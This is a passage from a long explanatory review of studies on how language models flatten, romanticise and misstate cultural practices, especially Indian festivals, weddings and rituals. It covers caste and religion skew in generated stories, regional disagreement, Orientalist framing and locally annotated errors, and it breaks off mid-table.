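The model favoured the General castes, which have the most prestige and have probably also had more written about them. They are a minority in all four states, so the model was not simply exaggerating the largest group. Religion fits the invented town better, since the model turned a large majority into nearly everyone. About 19% of people in Uttar Pradesh are Muslim, but none of the state's wedding stories that the researchers could classify were Muslim, whichever prompt they used.

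Asking for more variety changed the castes a great deal in three states, sometimes by too much, but outside Odisha it hardly changed the religion. The wording of the prompts may explain why. The caste prompts mentioned caste, which gave the model an obvious thing to change. The religion prompts never mentioned religion, so the model could make a birth story different by changing the village, ceremony and baby while keeping the family Hindu. Seth and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for another religion by name, because the model would simply have followed the instruction. An ordinary user who writes "Tell me another" is making a similarly weak request, and would need to know what is missing to make a better one.

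In Odisha, explicitly asking for variety made the model overrepresent smaller religions. Religions other than Hinduism and Islam account for 4% of the state's people but featured in 97% of the death stories written with that prompt. Many of these stories described "tribal" rituals with music and dance without naming the tribe, so the model had replaced one oversimplified portrayal with another. Odisha's stories also had the highest share of caste names that the researchers could not find anywhere, at 18.2% compared with 2.4% to 4.9% in the other states. Some of those names may be real, since even government records document minority castes poorly.

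Marriages between castes complicate the picture further, because the model exaggerated how common they are. In Rajasthan, about 2% of marriages are between people from different broad caste groups. In the stories written with the explicit prompt, about 60% were. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picked the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. Leaving out the Scheduled Tribes, the three remaining groups make up 31%, 48% and 21% of Rajasthan's population. The chance that two independent picks match is the sum of the squares of these shares, 0.37, so 63% of couples would be mixed, which is close to the share in the stories. But post-training might also have taught the model to prefer stories about tolerance, and these stories did dwell on "acceptance" and "barriers".

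Seth and colleagues think the overall pattern may be "winner-take-all", meaning that a small advantage in the training text becomes near-total dominance in the answers because models favour the likeliest output. Their data can't establish this. They ran the model at a temperature of 1, which corresponds to the first row of the invented table, so the method of picking words did not add to the majority, and the imbalance must already have been in the model's probabilities. It could have come from post-training or directly from the training texts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of GPT-4 Turbo's training texts about birth rituals in Rajasthan were Hindu.

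The study also has two weaknesses. Its statistical tests assume that the stories are independent, but each story prompted with "another" or "different" depended on the ones before it. The researchers also write that Hindus were overrepresented for every ritual in every state, yet at baseline only 83% of Odisha's death stories were Hindu, below the census share. Neither problem undermines the main finding about the baseline stories, where the caste gaps are very large. However, that finding covers only one old model, prompted only in English.

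### Five regions, five answers

Customs also vary by region within a religion. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 people, five each from northern, southern, eastern, western and central India, and asked each of them the same 611 questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an answer only if at least four of its five people agreed. This left 515 questions with an answer from at least one region, including 109 about festivals and rituals.

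People from all five regions gave the same answer to just two of the 109 festival questions (1.8%), the lowest rate of the eight topics. For traffic, it was 12 of 53. When asked about games at the harvest festival, southerners named *jallikattu*, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, while people from central India named kite flying. When asked which time of year brings the most discounts, people in the north, west and centre said Diwali. Southerners added their harvest festival, Pongal, and easterners said Durga Puja, the festival of the goddess Durga.

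The 1.8% somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. A question failed the test if the five people from any one region could not agree, and "silk" did not match "silk and cotton". The paper's headline figure of 39.4% comes from a less strict method, which counts only the 132 questions that every region answered. The stricter method used for festivals would give an overall figure of 10%. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions they had both answered, so Indians evidently have much in common. Five people recruited online can also hardly represent all of southern India, which has Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu speakers.

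Madhusudan and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. These are much newer than GPT-4 Turbo, though several now have successors. In one test, the question named the region and the model had to answer in a sentence. Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the answers were fully correct.

Most answers (61.3% to 75.3%) were partly correct, and only 10.6% to 17.8% were wrong. The model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was instructed to take off half a mark for any significant detail missing from the human answer, even if it was true. The researchers checked 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 simply said too much. For example, people in western India said they avoid wearing black on auspicious holidays, and Claude added the new moon, mourning periods and certain weekdays. Some of this extra detail may be the generic pan-Indian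 material that the researchers suspect, but a model that carefully mentioned local variation would also lose marks under these rules.

The other test is more informative about flattening. Its 79 multiple-choice questions named no region, and each option was the answer from one or more regions, with no label showing which. For example, a model might have to choose whether the usual gift for new parents is jewellery, bangles, clothes or sweets. On average, the eight models chose central India's answer 37% more often than they would have by picking at random, and northern India's 21% more often. They chose western India's answer 27% less often and eastern India's 18% less often.

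Every model leaned towards the centre and north, so the direction of the tilt is believable. The tilt is modest compared with the gaps in the caste stories, but the multiple-choice format may hide some of the effect. The options remind the model that other customs exist, whereas a question typed by a user comes without such a list. The rates also average over all 79 questions, so they would look the same whether a model varied its answers to each question or gave the same answer all 30 times. Only 18 of the questions were about festivals and rituals, too few to tell whether answers on those topics lean the same way.

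Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the tilt partly to the large amount of Hindi text online and partly to Bollywood, which they place in northern and central India. Bollywood is based in Mumbai, on the west coast, so at least that part of the explanation needs more work.

### Customs that few people wrote down

Regional customs such as kite flying are still well documented in writing. Anthropologists have long distinguished a widespread "Great Tradition", which scholars codify, from the "Little Traditions" that villages and other small communities pass on mostly by word of mouth. The god Shiva, for instance, belongs to the Great Tradition, while his local form Bhairav belongs to a Little Tradition. For *Through the Prism of Culture*, Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025) wrote twelve cases in which a Little Tradition departs from the widely known rule.

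In one case, a mechanic from a village in Uttar Pradesh asks whether all the local customs would allow him to marry a woman from the same village and caste. The widely known rules are to marry within one's caste but outside one's *gotra*, a group that traces itself to a common ancestor. In much of northern India, people of one caste in a village tend to live together and share a gotra, so custom also requires them to marry outside the village. The expected answer is therefore no, but all five models answered that the match was acceptable. Their answers accounted for the rules about caste and gotra but missed the one about the village.

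Chhikara and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which are now old, and marked both the choice and the explanation. Gemini chose correctly in ten of the twelve cases but explained only five correctly. GPT-4o got seven choices and five explanations right, and GPT-4o-mini got four and two. All five models got two cases entirely right: Brahmins who eat meat in Bengal, and Nayar wives in Kerala who stay in their mother's house after marriage. The prompts for both cases named the community and the place.

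The researchers tried several ways to improve the answers:

- Paraphrasing the case did not help, and Gemini fell from ten correct choices to six.
- Having a model first write down what it knew about the case raised GPT-4o from seven to ten, but Gemini again fell to six.
- Adding a hint about the tradition or region raised Llama from seven correct choices to eleven, and from three correct explanations to ten.
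- Translating the cases into the local language, such as Tamil or Assamese, did not improve any model's choices and made three models worse.

The hints worked best, but they revealed much of the answer. For the mechanic, the hint was to consider "the exogamy rules of a village in North India", and exogamy means marrying outside the group. Another hint named the ritual in question. The improvement does show that the models had often learned about a custom without using it. But Chhikara and colleagues point out that the person asking may not know the custom either, and so can't supply the hint.

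Each of the twelve cases is worth 8.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The answer key is also debatable. In one case, the expected answer is that women of the Chamar caste, who have long faced untouchability, have more independence than women of the wealthier Kshatriya castes because they earn wages. That is a generalisation about many millions of women. Another case relies partly on an anthropologist's article from 1938. A model that failed to repeat such claims may have differed from the literature without being wrong about village life.

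### Evidence from outside India

Madhusudan and colleagues outline how to repeat their study in China, comparing Cantonese lion dances with northern temple fairs and the torch festivals of the southwest, but they collected no answers there. The caste audit and the test of Little Traditions also covered only India. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* argues that researchers still have no systematic way to measure which cultures models are most likely to erase or distort.

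*C-Mining* (2026), which presents a method for finding culturally specific training material, includes a small example about Lunar New Year. When asked to compare Chinese and American New Year, the original model offered generic "vibrant parades". After training on the new material, it mentioned cleaning the house to sweep away bad luck and watching the Spring Festival Gala on television. The second answer is more concrete, but it is a single example chosen to show off the method. It also still describes one national version of the holiday and leaves out regional differences. For example, families in northern China typically eat dumplings on New Year's Eve, while many in the south eat rice cakes.

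*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, an older and larger study, covers cities rather than festivals. Qadri and colleagues collected 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities from PaLM, a Google model, and had people label their themes in December 2022. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were Western, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African and Asian cities focused more on the economy. The examples given for the "culture" label included museums, architecture, art and language, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the descriptions left out a city's festivals.

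Qadri and colleagues also asked its successor, PaLM 2, which city to visit for art, history, museums and other interests. South Asia came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey, and Varanasi accounted for 68% of the region's mentions. European regions were also represented mostly by single cities, with London accounting for every mention of northern Europe and Paris for 94% of those for western Europe. Both models are long obsolete, but their answers show that a culture can be very visible and still be reduced to one place.

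*CARTE* (2026), which tested models' knowledge of the regions of France, found a similar pattern. Models knew more about the Paris region and about France as a whole than about the other regions, and the order was similar across three families of models. Flattening evidently affects Western cultures too, and Bretons may have some of the same complaints as Bengalis, though French readers can more easily find another account.

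### When a short answer is fair

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone is not a fault. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* proposes that anyone who alleges erasure should say what the text plays down, what knowledge it should reflect, which existing injustice the omission repeats, and what a better text would look like.

The complaint against the invented 100-word answer about Diwali, which gave only Rama's story, passes this test. The answer leaves out Kali Puja, although a general-purpose chatbot should reflect what Bengalis have written about their own festival. The omission repeats an old habit of presenting northern Hindu custom as India's, and the answer could have mentioned Kali without being longer. The same complaint would fail against a calendar entry that reads "Diwali, Hindu festival of lights", since nobody could fit the regional versions into five words.

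*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* also questions whether population shares are the right standard. If GPT-4 Turbo had matched the census, about one in five of its stories about Uttar Pradesh would have been Muslim. That seems a sensible minimum for a story generator with millions of users. But it doesn't suit a teacher who wants one story for each community in the class, and a group that makes up 1% of a state would still appear in only one story in a hundred.

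The kind of text also matters. A story about one Hindu wedding in Lucknow doesn't imply anything about other families, so the problem appears only when hundreds of stories are all Hindu. An explanation that begins "At an Indian wedding, the couple walk around a sacred fire" generalizes to all Indian weddings, so even one is enough to mislead. So is one account that presents a single school of Hindu theology as the whole religion. Leaving a version out of a short answer is hardest to defend when including it would change what the reader does, as it would for the mechanic looking for a wife.

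Comparing meanings will not reliably catch such losses. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 texts in different varieties of English after models had rewritten them. On average, the models removed 10.26% of the cultural markers, such as honorifics and polite forms, often while keeping the overall meaning. Telling the models to preserve the markers reduced the loss by 29%. People who use a chatbot to polish an essay about their own Diwali could lose details in the same way.

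Adding more versions also has risks, as the unidentifiable caste names in the Odisha stories suggest. If a model can describe one custom accurately but three others poorly, it may do better to describe only that one and say who practices it.

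## Romantic, exotic and timeless descriptions

A description can mention every regional version of a festival and still mislead through its tone. Suppose a chatbot writes that on Diwali night "each flame whispers the wisdom of the ancestors". The sentence is flattering and can't be proved false, but it makes ordinary celebrations seem less authentic. A family in Pune, for example, may have bought LED lights online and argued about who would hang them.

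Romantic descriptions tend to reuse the same elements: scents, glowing colours, mystery, ancient wisdom, and a people always halfway between tradition and modernity. A short passage in *Narrative-Driven Travel Planning* (2025) has most of them. It describes a world "at the intersection of modern technology and ancient wisdom", in which the Chinese city of Nanjing is "a mysterious place full of historical charm". The passage is part of a prompt, where it shows the model an example of what to write, so some of the romance in models' answers comes from people asking for it.

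### Stock words for food and travel

The most careful study of this vocabulary in text is about restaurants. For *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews* (2023), Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 58,000 reviews of imaginary restaurants. They varied the cuisine, the price and how satisfied the customer was, then looked for adjectives that were unusually common for one region's food. These are some of them:

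| Restaurants | Typical adjectives |
|---|---|
| American | fried, soulful, rustic, dry, mediocre, terrible, overpriced |
| European | romantic, charming, traditional, cozy, exquisite, stuffy |
| Latin American | vibrant, lively, colorful, energetic, festive |
| Asian | aromatic, fragrant, serene, soothing, peaceful, modern |

The prompts asked for unhappy customers at every kind of restaurant, but "mediocre" and "terrible" were typical only of the American ones. The model apparently used plain words to criticize American food and more atmospheric ones for all other food. "Traditional", which Li and colleagues counted as a sign of foreignness, was more typical of European restaurants than of Asian ones, and "modern" was typical of Asian ones, so the list doesn't fit a simple contrast between a modern West and a traditional East.

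Travel writing has its own stock phrases. *C2PO* (2025), a paper on bias in language models, reprints a model-written blog post that calls Hawaii a "tropical paradise" with a "rich cultural heritage". The post praises a show of "traditional dances, songs, and crafts" but doesn't name any of the dances. Travel blogs praise most places, so one post is weak evidence. The recommendations in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* are better evidence because they show the purposes a model associates with a place. PaLM 2 seldom suggested African cities, and it did so only in narrow contexts, such as when a user wanted to see "authentic places".

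### The festival that saves the village

Generated stories can romanticise tradition through their plots. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In one of the stories for Ghana, a village's young people have forgotten their traditions because they are "absorbed in smartphones and the lure of the city". The heroine organises a festival, teaches everyone the old dances and revives the village.

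Rettberg and Wigers found almost the same plot in the American stories, in which a woman comes home from the big city and saves her small town with a community event. The model's stories seem to be nostalgic wherever they are set, even though the plot looks typical of stories about a people caught between tradition and modernity. The exceptions include some of the Indian stories, in which the main character wants to leave the village and get an education, but in many of these the character later comes back.

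The use of the supernatural varies by country. The American stories have no supernatural elements. Their most common symbol is the railway, and 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, girls wander into forests and meet guardian spirits, and 20 of the 50 are called "The Whispering Pines". In Norway's best-known folktales, by contrast, the hero leaves home to seek his fortune and never thinks of returning. So the stories about a rich Western European country are also mystical, and the United States is the exception. Rettberg and Wigers closely read only the stories from Norway, the United States, Israel and Palestine and sampled the others, so they can't say how many of the 11,800 stories have plots that centre on a festival.

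Other work on stories does find a difference between Western and non-Western characters. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of model-written children's stories, in which tales about non-Western children dwelt on traditional themes more often than on modern ones. This finding calls for some caution, because in the paper's own 350,000 stories in eight languages, patterns measured in English, mostly about gender, did not always hold in the other languages. Indian annotators for *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) also marked clichés among the faults in model-written stories.

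### Why scores for tone miss it

Developers and researchers commonly check a model's text for bias with software that scores its tone. For example, *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) uses four measures: how often the model refused to answer, toxicity (how likely the text is to offend), sentiment (how positive its wording is) and regard (how favourably it portrays the group it mentions).

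Two invented sentences describe the same evening. The first is "For this ancient people, every lamp is a prayer," and the second is "The matches were damp, my uncle swore, and we lit the lamps an hour late." Software would probably score the first better on sentiment and toxicity, but anyone who has been to a family festival would learn more from the second. Training a model to improve these scores would therefore push it towards writing sentences like the first.

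*Marked Personas* (2023), a study of how models describe people from different groups, also concludes that replacing negative words with positive ones is not enough, because a positive word can still reduce a group to a fixed essence. Luo and colleagues compared restaurant reviews with the same level of customer satisfaction and found that GPT-3.5 used words such as "exotic", "different" and "foreign" slightly more often for Asian and Latin American restaurants than for American ones, but no more often for European ones. A sentiment score would not show this difference, since the customers were equally satisfied. Words such as "authentic" and "handmade" were more common in reviews of all three groups of foreign restaurants than in reviews of American ones, by about the same amount.

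Regard may be a better measure than sentiment. Shahid says it catches some condescending language that sounds positive, but argues that structural patterns need a separate measure.

### The Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score

GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon3-7B-Instruct 2.18 on Shahid's score, which is based on Said's *Orientalism*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded seven dimensions from 0, if the pattern was absent, to 3, if it organised the whole response, and the overall score is their average. Shahid asked both models 140 opening questions between October 2024 and January 2025 and followed each with three more, for a total of 280 conversations.

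| Dimension | A high rating means that the model | GPT-4 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | treats the region as one uniform whole | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Agency gap | shows its people as acted upon, seldom as acting | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Epistemic center | uses Western ways of analysis as if they were universal | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Intelligibility asymmetry | explains events there by culture, and Western events by institutions | 1.89 | 2.26 |
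| Temporal asymmetry | places the region at an earlier stage, on its way to modernity | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Exoticization | makes the region enchanting or deficient | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Legitimacy and authority | dismisses local authority with labels such as "strongman" | 1.77 | 1.64 |

Both models have their lowest rating on exoticization, so the overall scores are poor evidence that models romanticize non-Western practices. The exoticization row also combines enchantment with contempt, because in Said's account both place the East outside ordinary reason, so a rating of 1 could come from either. The row on time is closer to the "timeless" description of a festival, and the models did worse on it.

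Shahid uses the term "Said-washing" for disclaiming a generalisation and then making it. It was less common in Falcon's conversations (62.9%) than in GPT-4's (87.9%). Mentioning diversity matters only if it changes the explanation that follows. It did in one conversation, where GPT-4 was asked whose experience disappears when people generalise about a region and named Kurds, Yazidis, Bahá'ís and Berbers. Claude rated that conversation 0 on all seven dimensions. Claude identified a real challenge to GPT-4's assumptions in 125 conversations, but GPT-4 rethought its answer in only 24 of them. In most of the others, it added caveats and kept its original framework.

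These figures depend heavily on one person's judgment. Shahid is the only author, and adjusted the scoring guide until Claude's ratings of 20 pilot conversations matched Shahid's. No independent raters checked the results. The two models also differ greatly in size. Small models write flatter, less qualified prose, which Claude may have rated as more Orientalist, so Falcon's higher score doesn't show that building a model in Abu Dhabi makes it more Orientalist. Shahid acknowledges this and proposes testing a Western model of Falcon's size.

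The questions are a further problem for anyone interested in festivals, because they are mostly political and social, and none of their seven categories is about ritual or celebration. Some also encourage the generalising that the score penalises. One asked how people frame citizens' contributions to political debate in "Middle Eastern and Western contexts", and any answer in those terms already generalises. GPT-4 described Middle Eastern debate as "restricted", "state-controlled" and "closely monitored", and scored 2.57. Shahid objects that the answer treated Western democracy as the unstated norm, which may be fair, but several governments in the region do restrict and monitor debate, so a high score evidently doesn't mean that an answer is untrue.

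### The same costume for every occasion

Image generators offer a useful comparison because costumes and flags are easier to count than attitudes. Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, gave three generators prompts such as "festivals in India" for twelve countries. Pictures of festivals in Eastern countries, a group that included Brazil and Russia, averaged 6.80 cultural symbols, compared with 4.38 for Western countries. On a modernity scale from 1 to 5, the Eastern pictures averaged 2.25 and the Western ones 3.45. The Western pictures had more political symbols, such as flags, at 3.13 compared with 0.18.

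Across all subjects, however, the pictures of France and Germany resembled those of the Eastern countries. Zhao and Liu conclude that the divide now separates the United States and Britain from other countries, which is consistent with the example of the Norwegian forest spirits. Their festival result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test may have counted every picture four times. Twelve countries and three generators give 36 festival pictures, but the reported test implies 144 observations, and four models coded each picture.

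*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell exoticism from merely colourful detail. It treats exoticism as the exaggeration of some features of a culture, often with a loss of accurate detail. The researchers reasoned that an exoticised person will wear the same costume whatever they are doing. To test this, they had Stable Diffusion draw 25 pictures for each prompt, using prompts such as "person from Libya" and "person from Libya getting groceries", and used software to measure how similar the pictures were.

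A similarity near 1 means that the activity made very little difference. The average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, where people cooked in aprons and hiked with poles. It was 0.74 for 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania, and 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. Egyptians wore a pharaoh's headcloth on an aeroplane, and Mexicans wore sombreros at home. The fault also occurs within Western countries. When prompted for Indigenous Americans in caps, the generator still showed them in feathered headgear.

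### When a festival is meant to dazzle

Grand descriptions suit festivals better than everyday activities such as cooking, because people dress up, hang lights and set off fireworks to impress. An account of Diwali with no splendour would also be inaccurate. Insiders use grand language too, as India's Press Information Bureau did with its phrase "timeless principles". One could fairly argue that the models have learned how people talk about their own celebrations.

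The closest evidence for this defence comes from a study that argues the opposite. *Cultural Authenticity* (Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared answers about nine countries from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku with residents' written survey answers about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most to them. All three models departed from the residents' priorities in nearly the same way, with correlations of about 0.97 between their errors. The paper suggests that the models share a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for an outsider's attention to whatever is striking and easy to consume.

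But the residents' own answers resembled the contents of a guidebook. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the topics they mentioned, and values and beliefs less than 7%. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya, and a French one named the baguette, the beret and snails. The word "artifacts" in the question may have led people to name monuments, but they were evidently willing to mention the showy parts of their culture.

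The high correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the models cover all eleven topics fairly evenly. If three models each gave every topic an equal share, their errors would match perfectly, since all three would differ from the residents in the same way. That would show that the models cover topics thoroughly but prioritize them poorly, not that they describe a country as a tourist would.

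Removing tradition from the answers would not be a sensible remedy either. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), which reports the wider survey, recommends that developers prioritize religion and tradition when they represent a culture.

Comparing descriptions could help separate celebration from exoticism. The costume test could be adapted to text by asking a model to describe a family on Diwali night and again on an ordinary Tuesday. Incense and ancestral wisdom in the Tuesday description would suggest exoticism. Another test is to use the same prompt wording for Diwali and Christmas and check whether both descriptions include the shopping and the washing-up. If only the Christmas description includes chores, the model is describing Diwali as a show rather than as part of life.

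It would also help to compare a model's description with what insiders write for each other, since they may write differently for visitors. In 2.1 million Yelp reviews, Luo and colleagues found that reviewers of Asian and Latin American restaurants mentioned authenticity more in areas with fewer Asian and Hispanic residents. This suggests outsiders care more about the label. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers knew the restaurants' postcodes but not who wrote the reviews, and words such as "exotic" did not follow the same pattern.

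The simplest check, which needs no data, is to change the country's name and see whether the sentence still fits. The earlier invented sentence about a million trembling flames that awaken the ancient soul of India would fit Thailand's floating lamps at Loy Krathong equally well. "The street smells of gunpowder until morning, and the dog is under the bed" is just as vivid and describes something that happens at Diwali.

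## Wrong rituals, objects and places

A description can be concrete and unsentimental but still wrong. In one model-written story, women celebrate Bathukamma, a flower festival in southern India, by carrying flower arrangements on their heads, singing and circling a small pool of water. A reader from the region objected that the women dance around the flowers, which stand on plates, and never around a pool. Someone who has never seen the festival would have no reason to suspect this mistake, because the story includes the festival's flowers, songs and circling.

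The example comes from *TALES*, in which Bhagat and colleagues asked people across India to mark errors in stories set in their home towns. Readers with local knowledge can catch mistakes that a researcher with a search engine would probably miss.

### Seven kinds of fault

Bhagat and colleagues began by finding out what people object to. GPT-4 wrote stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in particular places, and people who knew those places read them. Nine readers discussed the stories in three groups, and 15 others commented individually. All of them came from one academic institution in India, and their average age was about 24. The researchers sorted the objections into seven categories:

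| Category | What happens in the story | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a piece of Maharashtrian jewellery | Only the bride and groom wear it |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | "How rich is the person?" |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a man in a South Indian home | Many people there prefer tea |
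| Oversimplification | The narrator calls the floor art at a Kolkata wedding *rangoli* | The local art is *alpana* |
| Factual error | A character visits a named market in Guntur | The market doesn't exist |
| Linguistic error | The narrator translates *phuphaji* as "aunt" | It means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | The conductor of a school bus hands a girl a paper ticket | School buses have no tickets |

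Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors are misstatements. Clichés and unlikely scenarios overlap with romanticising, and oversimplification is close to flattening. But the boundaries between these categories are loose. The mistake about *phuphaji* counts as a language error, although it is about family structure. Another story has a temple priest called Father Thomas, which Bhagat and colleagues classed as a logic error.

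One participant summed up the stories' clichés by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India."

### Festivals with one detail wrong

Several of the festival errors look like details borrowed from a neighbouring custom. In a story about Sankranthi, the January harvest festival, people light the bonfire at sunset, but the reader pointed out that they should light it early in the morning on the first day. People in Punjab light bonfires in the evening for Lohri, which falls at almost the same date, so the model may have used a northern custom for a southern festival. The pool at Bathukamma could have a similar origin, since people float the flowers on water when the festival ends.

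Another story describes "Mangala Gowri Jayanthi" as a town festival that once marked the rhythm of a man's life. The reader pointed out that the observance is called Mangala Gowri Vratam and that families keep it at home instead of gathering in temples. A *vratam* is a vow or ritual observance, while a *jayanthi* is a birth anniversary, which people often celebrate publicly.

Other errors have no obvious source. In one story, students perform the "Onam Ottam", a dance that imitates a galloping horse, at Kerala's harvest festival of Onam. The reader said no such dance exists. In another, a wedding among the Meitei people of Manipur opens with the feast that should come near the end. In another wedding story, the bride's family says goodbye to her on the last of several days, but in the reader's community, the bride leaves on the day of the ceremony.

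The mistakes are small and wouldn't spoil a story for an outsider, but a teacher who used the Sankranthi story to plan a school celebration would light the fire about twelve hours late.

### The main study

Bhagat and colleagues then wrote twelve prompts for stories of about 1,000 words, each set in a named city, town or village. The subjects included local festivals, weddings, prayer services, markets and family disagreements. Six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the stories: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 32B, which its makers designed to be multilingual and multicultural.

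The 108 annotators came from 71 places and together covered 13 Indian languages. Each read five stories set in a place they knew well, partly in English and partly in their own language. They highlighted passages, chose a category for each and wrote down what was wrong. In 540 stories, they marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.42 per story or about one in every five sentences. They marked at least one passage in 88% of the stories.

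To compare the models fairly, the researchers also counted culturally specific items, which are words tied to a culture, such as kinship terms and the names of dishes, garments or rituals. They used GPT-4.1 to extract these items from the stories and the marked passages. The annotators rated relatability themselves, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Marks per story | Items per story | Items per sentence | Items misrepresented | Relatability |
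|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama's stories had the fewest marked errors, but Gemini misrepresented a smaller share of the cultural items it included. Both misrepresented about four items per story, and Gemini included nearly twice as many items. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that Llama may avoid mistakes by writing generic stories with little culture in them. But in the table, Llama used as many items per sentence as Gemini, so its stories probably had fewer items because they were shorter.

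A model's purpose is an unreliable guide to how well it performs. Aya's makers built it to serve many languages and cultures, but it came last, with twice as many marks per story as Gemini.

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more marks than English stories, and those in nine languages with less training text, including Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, had about four times as many. Most of the increase came from linguistic errors, so someone who asks for a festival story in Telugu is likely to get noticeably worse prose than someone who asks in English.

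Strictly cultural inaccuracies, by contrast, were less common in languages with less text. They averaged 0.8 per story in English, 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in the languages with the least text. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of cultural items in those stories. That can't be the whole explanation, because stories averaged about 70 items and the median story in the last group had only 11 fewer than the median English one. Annotators correcting broken sentences may have paid less attention to the rituals.

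Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more mark than those set in cities of a million or more, and this held for every model except Aya. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most, while logical errors showed no consistent trend. This is what one would expect if the models had read less about small towns. The effect is small by the usual statistical standards, and stories set in large cities also contained mistakes.

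Most of the cultural inaccuracies were about social practices, which include festivals and rituals. Factual errors were usually about geography. Many mistakes were also about food, such as describing *dosa* batter as being kneaded like dough. Fewer were about history and kinship.

### How much of the 88% is about culture

Bhagat and colleagues write in the abstract of *TALES* that 88% of the stories contain "cultural inaccuracies". The figure covers all seven categories, so it includes stories whose only fault is one spelling mistake. Strict cultural inaccuracies are much rarer. If an average of 0.8 errors per story were scattered at random among the English stories, about 45% of those stories would have none.

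Counting only that category would understate the models' cultural errors, since it would leave out Father Thomas and the misnamed uncle. The rate of errors that a local person would call cultural is probably between 0.8 and the full count, but the published figures don't show where.

The guidelines also encouraged annotators to mark a lot by asking for "any and all comments" about things that seemed weird or out of place. They explained that clichés, unlikely scenes and vague descriptions are not necessarily errors. Some of the resulting marks have little to do with culture. One annotator objected to pupils absorbed in their phones, because schools generally don't allow them. Another doubted that a teenager would spend hours meditating. The 108 annotators read five stories each, and only one annotator read each story, so nobody could confirm or dispute an objection.

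Some prompts encourage clichés, so the researchers are partly responsible for the clichés in the resulting stories. One prompt has a tourist "welcomed into their way of life" by a local family. In another, a young person is torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. In a third, elders propose a solution based on belief or tradition while others propose a modern, logical one. A human author given these prompts would also struggle to avoid stock characters such as wise grandmothers and conflicted teenagers.

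The most serious omission is a set of stories written by people, without which it is hard to say whether 5.42 marks is a lot. Readers would surely also mark some things in a Delhi novelist's story about a wedding in a small town in Odisha. Many of the things readers highlighted evidently had little effect on how relatable they found a story, since the rank correlation between marks and relatability ratings was only -0.27, where -1 would mean that more marks always went with a lower rating.

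The Bathukamma pool is still an error. An average of 0.8 means that five English stories contain about four cultural inaccuracies in total, and the reader who found them may well have missed others. The comparison between English and Indian languages is more reliable than the headline figure, because the same annotators read both with the same instructions.

### Turning mistakes into questions

A model that writes that women circle a pool may never have learned what they circle, or it may have learned the custom and failed to use it. Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into questions to find out which was more common.

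A model turned annotated mistakes into questions that anyone could answer without the story. For example, one story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, at the Polo Ground, and the annotator wrote that it stands in the Khongjom War Memorial. The model received the story, the passage and the comment, and wrote the question "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi located in Manipur?" People then checked whether each question was valid, had a single answer and concerned culture, and rewrote or discarded those that failed. This left 1,683 questions, 568 of them in English and the rest in Indian languages. The set is small compared with the large question banks that other researchers have built, but every question started from a mistake that a model had made.

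All six models answered every question in the set, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table also gives each model's score on the questions that came from its own stories.

| Model | English, all | English, own mistakes | Indian languages, all | Indian languages, own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
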